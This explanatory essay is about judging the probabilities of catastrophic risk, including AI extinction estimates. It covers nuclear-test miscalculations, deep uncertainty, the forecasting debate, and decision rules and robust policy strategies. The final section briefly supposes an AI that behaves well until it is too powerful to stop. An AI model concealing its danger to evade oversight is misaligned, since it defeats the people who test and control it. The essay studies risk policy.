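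Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that readers should believe the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should use one in a million, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the report's figure.

### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

American nuclear weapons scientists made one famous calculation that was right and another that was badly wrong. The second was for the Castle Bravo bomb, whose 15-megaton blast was two and a half times what its designers expected. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride in which 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. Most of the rest was lithium-7.

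When neutrons hit lithium-6, they produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases energy. The designers overlooked that fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test as 6 to 7 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. The actual yield was nearly double the top of the wider range. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues class the wrong prediction as a failure of the model, because the physicists understood nuclear reactions in general but left out an important one. More precise measurements of lithium-6 would have narrowed the predicted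 range but not moved it much closer to the actual yield.

The other calculation was about whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 at a meeting of physicists planning the first atomic bomb. An explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough heat to fuse the nitrogen around them, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen, and the army tested the first bomb in July 1945.

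Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculations in 1946. A nuclear reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it as radiation. They found that the losses were greater at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

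At the most dangerous temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have reached that temperature, and another physical effect would have added to the losses. The three physicists still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Nielsen is glad that the scientists were wrong about lithium and right about nitrogen. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and one calculation was more vulnerable to error than the other. The designers of Castle Bravo had to predict the size of the explosion, and leaving out one reaction was enough to make the prediction wrong. To rule out igniting the atmosphere, scientists only had to know whether energy losses would exceed energy gains, so a mistake would have mattered only if it was larger than the margin between them. For the same reason,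 a forecast of whether a disaster will happen can sometimes be more reliable than a forecast of when, if the margin is wide.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, was prepared to stop it if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability. If Compton did use that limit, it would have been very hard to meet. If the calculation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have had to be below 3 in 1,000, and nobody could measure that risk.

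### Deep uncertainty and ranges of probability

The physicists at least had a theory to calculate from. Under deep uncertainty, people lack an agreed model or agreed probabilities. This is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who insisted in 1921 that uncertainty is radically different from risk. *Knightian Uncertainty* gives the example of people who know that an action could have any of five bad outcomes but know little or nothing about how likely each one is.

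Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that general-purpose AI systems often create this problem, even for ordinary harms. To assess the risk from an earthquake, engineers estimate how strong it might be, how many people live nearby and how well their buildings would withstand it. But users keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI, so its developers do not know who might be harmed or how. They can foresee that somebody will use it to write malicious software, but they have no clear way to assign this a probability before many people have the system.

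Analysts can sometimes give a range when they cannot justify a single number. Suppose an argument makes disaster 99% likely, the chance of a flaw is somewhere between 5 and 40%, and the risk given a flaw is between 1 and 50%. The lowest overall risk is

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 60%,

and the highest is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 97%.

A range can also show how firmly a probability is known, which a single number does not. Suppose one jar holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person might give a 50% chance of drawing red from either. If she then draws ten red balls in a row from each, replacing the ball each time, her estimate for the next draw should stay at 50% for the first jar. For the second, Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or about 92%. An estimate of the danger from AI is more like the one for the second jar, so whoever gives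 it should expect new evidence to change it a lot.

Giving a range still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the ends, and a range from 0 to 100% is useless even though it cannot be wrong.

Some people reject the idea of deep uncertainty. They point out that anyone who has to act will do so as if some outcomes were more likely than others, so they think she might as well write down the probabilities. This is a good reason to give a best guess when a decision is due, but it does not make the guess more accurate or oblige other people to accept it.

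### Extinction estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against giving such guesses to governments, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They think a forecaster can justify a probability by looking at similar past cases, but they see none similar enough to human extinction from AI. She can also calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from thousands of observed small impacts, and they use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide.

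Forecasters can rely only on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Most superforecasters put it below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer and no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster.

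They also argue that a good record on other questions would not help. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, ten thousand times too high, but her expected Brier score on such an event would be worse by only about 0.01², or 0.0001. If the questions covered events of all probabilities, luck on the more likely ones would hide this difference. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

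That result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. A tester could instead ask only about very unlikely events. If the cautious forecaster gave each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1% chance, and her estimates were right, about ten would happen. The chance that none would happen is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so if none did, she would almost certainly be overestimating. So testers can, in principle, detect when a forecaster exaggerates unlikely dangers. The more serious difficulty is that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods may be no good at forecasting extinction from AI.

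Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high, partly because people worried about AI extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive. They think it is up to those who want restrictions to justify their figures.

Their objection is partly political, because they believe a democratic state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models openly, it would have to justify the ban to the people who lost by it, and "a forecaster said 10%" would be a poor justification. They do accept forecasts of things people can check, such as AI's effect on jobs.

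Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still forecast, but more vaguely. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers will interpret differently. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some newspaper articles from those weeks suggested that Russia would invade, and others suggested that it wouldn't.

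Numbers also let readers check whether estimates are consistent, as one of her examples happens to show. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if it did. These figures conflict, because a 1% chance of an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her.

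The Ukraine example supports Hickman less than it seems to, because the forecasters could draw on earlier invasions and daily reports of troop movements, and they soon learned the answer. The example shows that numerical forecasts can be useful for an unusual event, but not that an estimate of the probability of extinction is accurate.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a different reply, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather might make the shuttle's rubber seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to decide using whatever rough and disputed probabilities they have.

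A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no more past cases or theory behind it than the estimates they reject. Their argument is a convincing reason for governments not to treat a 10% estimate of that risk as a measurement. It doesn't show that governments should refuse to restrict AI, since that decision also depends on guesses about the danger.

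### Two ways of stating a belief

Some of this disagreement comes from people using the same probability to mean different things. Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated these questions with Yudkowsky, says that some people report the probability their own model of the future implies, while others first adjust it for everything the model might have missed. People in the second group would rarely give 90% to anything unprecedented.

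Ngo defends the adjustment by pointing out that people often do not know which questions to ask. Someone in 1823 who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would have compared it with the sciences she knew and could not have considered computer science.

Suppose a researcher says there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone. If a listener assumes she has already allowed for unknown possibilities, he will think she is claiming to foresee the future better than anyone can. They will then argue about how much anyone can know, and he will never hear her reasons.

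Ngo proposes that a forecaster describe her model first, for example by saying that she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. If she makes a claim about the world, she should word it so that it stays true under a larger allowance for the unknown, for example "we're probably all going to die" rather than "we're all going to die". If she gives a number, she should say whether it includes that allowance.

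This also prevents a mistake in using the formula for model error. If the researcher has already reduced her estimate from 99% to 81% because she might be wrong, a listener who reduces it again for the same reason will get an estimate that is too low.

A forecaster could also report the unknown part separately, for example as 60% disaster, 10% survival and 30% something she cannot foresee. The risk is then 60% if all the unforeseen outcomes are harmless and 90% if none are. Ngo admits that people often add the unforeseen share to whichever side does not have the burden of proof, a practice he considers unprincipled.

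Several commenters thought the disagreement went deeper than wording. One said unpredictability made him more pessimistic, because it is hard to make a system safe if nobody can predict when it will gain important abilities. Another wanted people to say how their models might fail, so that others could look for the signs. Someone who believes the future is unknowable can do this too, by explaining which part of the forecast is impossible and why.

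### What a decision needs

A policymaker may not need to settle these arguments, because the same action can be the best choice under many different probabilities. A risk researcher in a discussion on Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends starting with the decision and working out which probability would change it.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. It pays on average if

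*p* × 100 > 1,

where *p* is the probability of the loss without the precaution. The threshold is therefore 1%. One adviser who believes the risk is 5% and another who believes it is 50% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should recommend the precaution. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, at 3% and 0.38%, would recommend different actions although their estimates are closer together in percentage points.

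The threshold depends on the precaution as well as the danger. If the precaution prevents the loss only half the time, it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 2%. If it works perfectly but costs 20, the threshold is 20%, and the advisers at 5% and 50% no longer agree about taking it. Evidence strong enough to justify testing AI models before release might therefore be far too weak to justify stopping all AI research.

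A range from 0.1% to 50% lies on both sides of the 1% threshold, so it settles nothing by itself. An official who was willing to weigh the two ends could still decide. The precaution would pay if she gave the 50% estimate a weight of at least about 2%, since

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%.

Someone who thinks there is no basis for weighting the estimates needs another rule. One is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst average loss is 50 without the precaution, and the loss is always 1 with it, so the precaution is the better option under maximin. This would be true even if the precaution cost 49 and hardly anyone believed the 50% estimate. Another rule is to minimise the greatest regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. If the precaution costs 30, the greatest regret from taking it is 29.9, when the risk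 is really 0.1%. The greatest regret from doing nothing is 20, when the risk is really 50%. At that cost, the precaution is worth taking under maximin but not under the regret rule.

Maximin is also less helpful if both options could end in catastrophe. Someone who fears that stopping AI in democratic countries would let a dictatorship build it first cannot avoid the worst case simply by stopping.

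If a loss is a billion times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above one in a billion, but nobody can reliably estimate risks that small. Critics call it "Pascal's mugging" when someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost any demand. Ord and colleagues considered whether their own method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since that might somehow end the world. They answered that, with no plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

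*Big Bang, Low Bar* sets the problem aside for AI because the claimed risks are far from tiny, but the superforecasters' estimates show that not everyone accepts those claims. A government that spends a little on AI safety because the risk might be 3% is making an ordinary decision. But a government that counted every person who might ever live would have to make AI risk its top priority even if the probability were one in a billion, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to that.

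### Strategies that work in several futures

A government can look for a robust strategy, one that works reasonably well across the whole range of probabilities, instead of choosing the best action for one of them. Suppose again that the possible loss is 100 and the risk is either 0.1% or 50%. A testing programme costs 1 and removes 60% of the danger. A ban costs 10 and removes 90%. These numbers are invented. The table gives the average total cost of each choice.

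| Choice | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 50 |
| Testing programme | 1.04 | 21 |
| Ban | 10.01 | 15 |

The testing programme is not the best choice in either case, but it is never more than 6 worse than the best. Doing nothing could be 35 worse, and the ban almost 10 worse. If the tests revealed in time that the risk was high, the government could impose the ban. The total would be 1 + 10 + 5 = 16, nearly as good as banning the technology from the start.

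Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report of April 2026, recommend this kind of approach to advanced AI. They study when AI will match people at most valuable work, not how likely it is to cause extinction. Their reasoning about decisions can still apply to that danger, because it does not depend on a particular date. They disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft under their direction, and that they checked and revised it.

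If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. People who argue for preparing early often compare this harm only with the money they might waste by preparing too soon. But premature rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back AI that would help defenders, and discourage research. People rarely notice these harms, because nobody can count inventions that never happened. An advocate can also justify almost any spending by mentioning a possible catastrophe.

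Sarma and colleagues therefore separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. A government that hires technical experts, learns to test AI systems and tracks their abilities will benefit whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near future make most sense if such AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state openly which timeline they are assuming and to reconsider the policies as evidence arrives.

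Governments should respond to a dangerous ability when a model first shows it, before the public can use the model. They can adjust support for workers once they see changes in jobs and wages, but they have to set up the programmes beforehand. They should fund research steadily, because laboratories and skilled people take years to develop.

The researchers suggest signs that should prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research, but they advise against tying a fixed response to each sign. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. Officials need discretion to judge what an event means, but a review with no agreed consequences is easy to ignore, especially when competitors are close behind.

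The strategy also depends on having time to respond. In the example above, testing followed by a ban works only if the tests reveal the danger before the loss occurs. If the tests come too late, or the AI behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, the average cost in the high-risk case stays at 21 or more, and an immediate ban would have been better. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest timelines they consider credible. They advise governments to start at once with the measures that take the least time.
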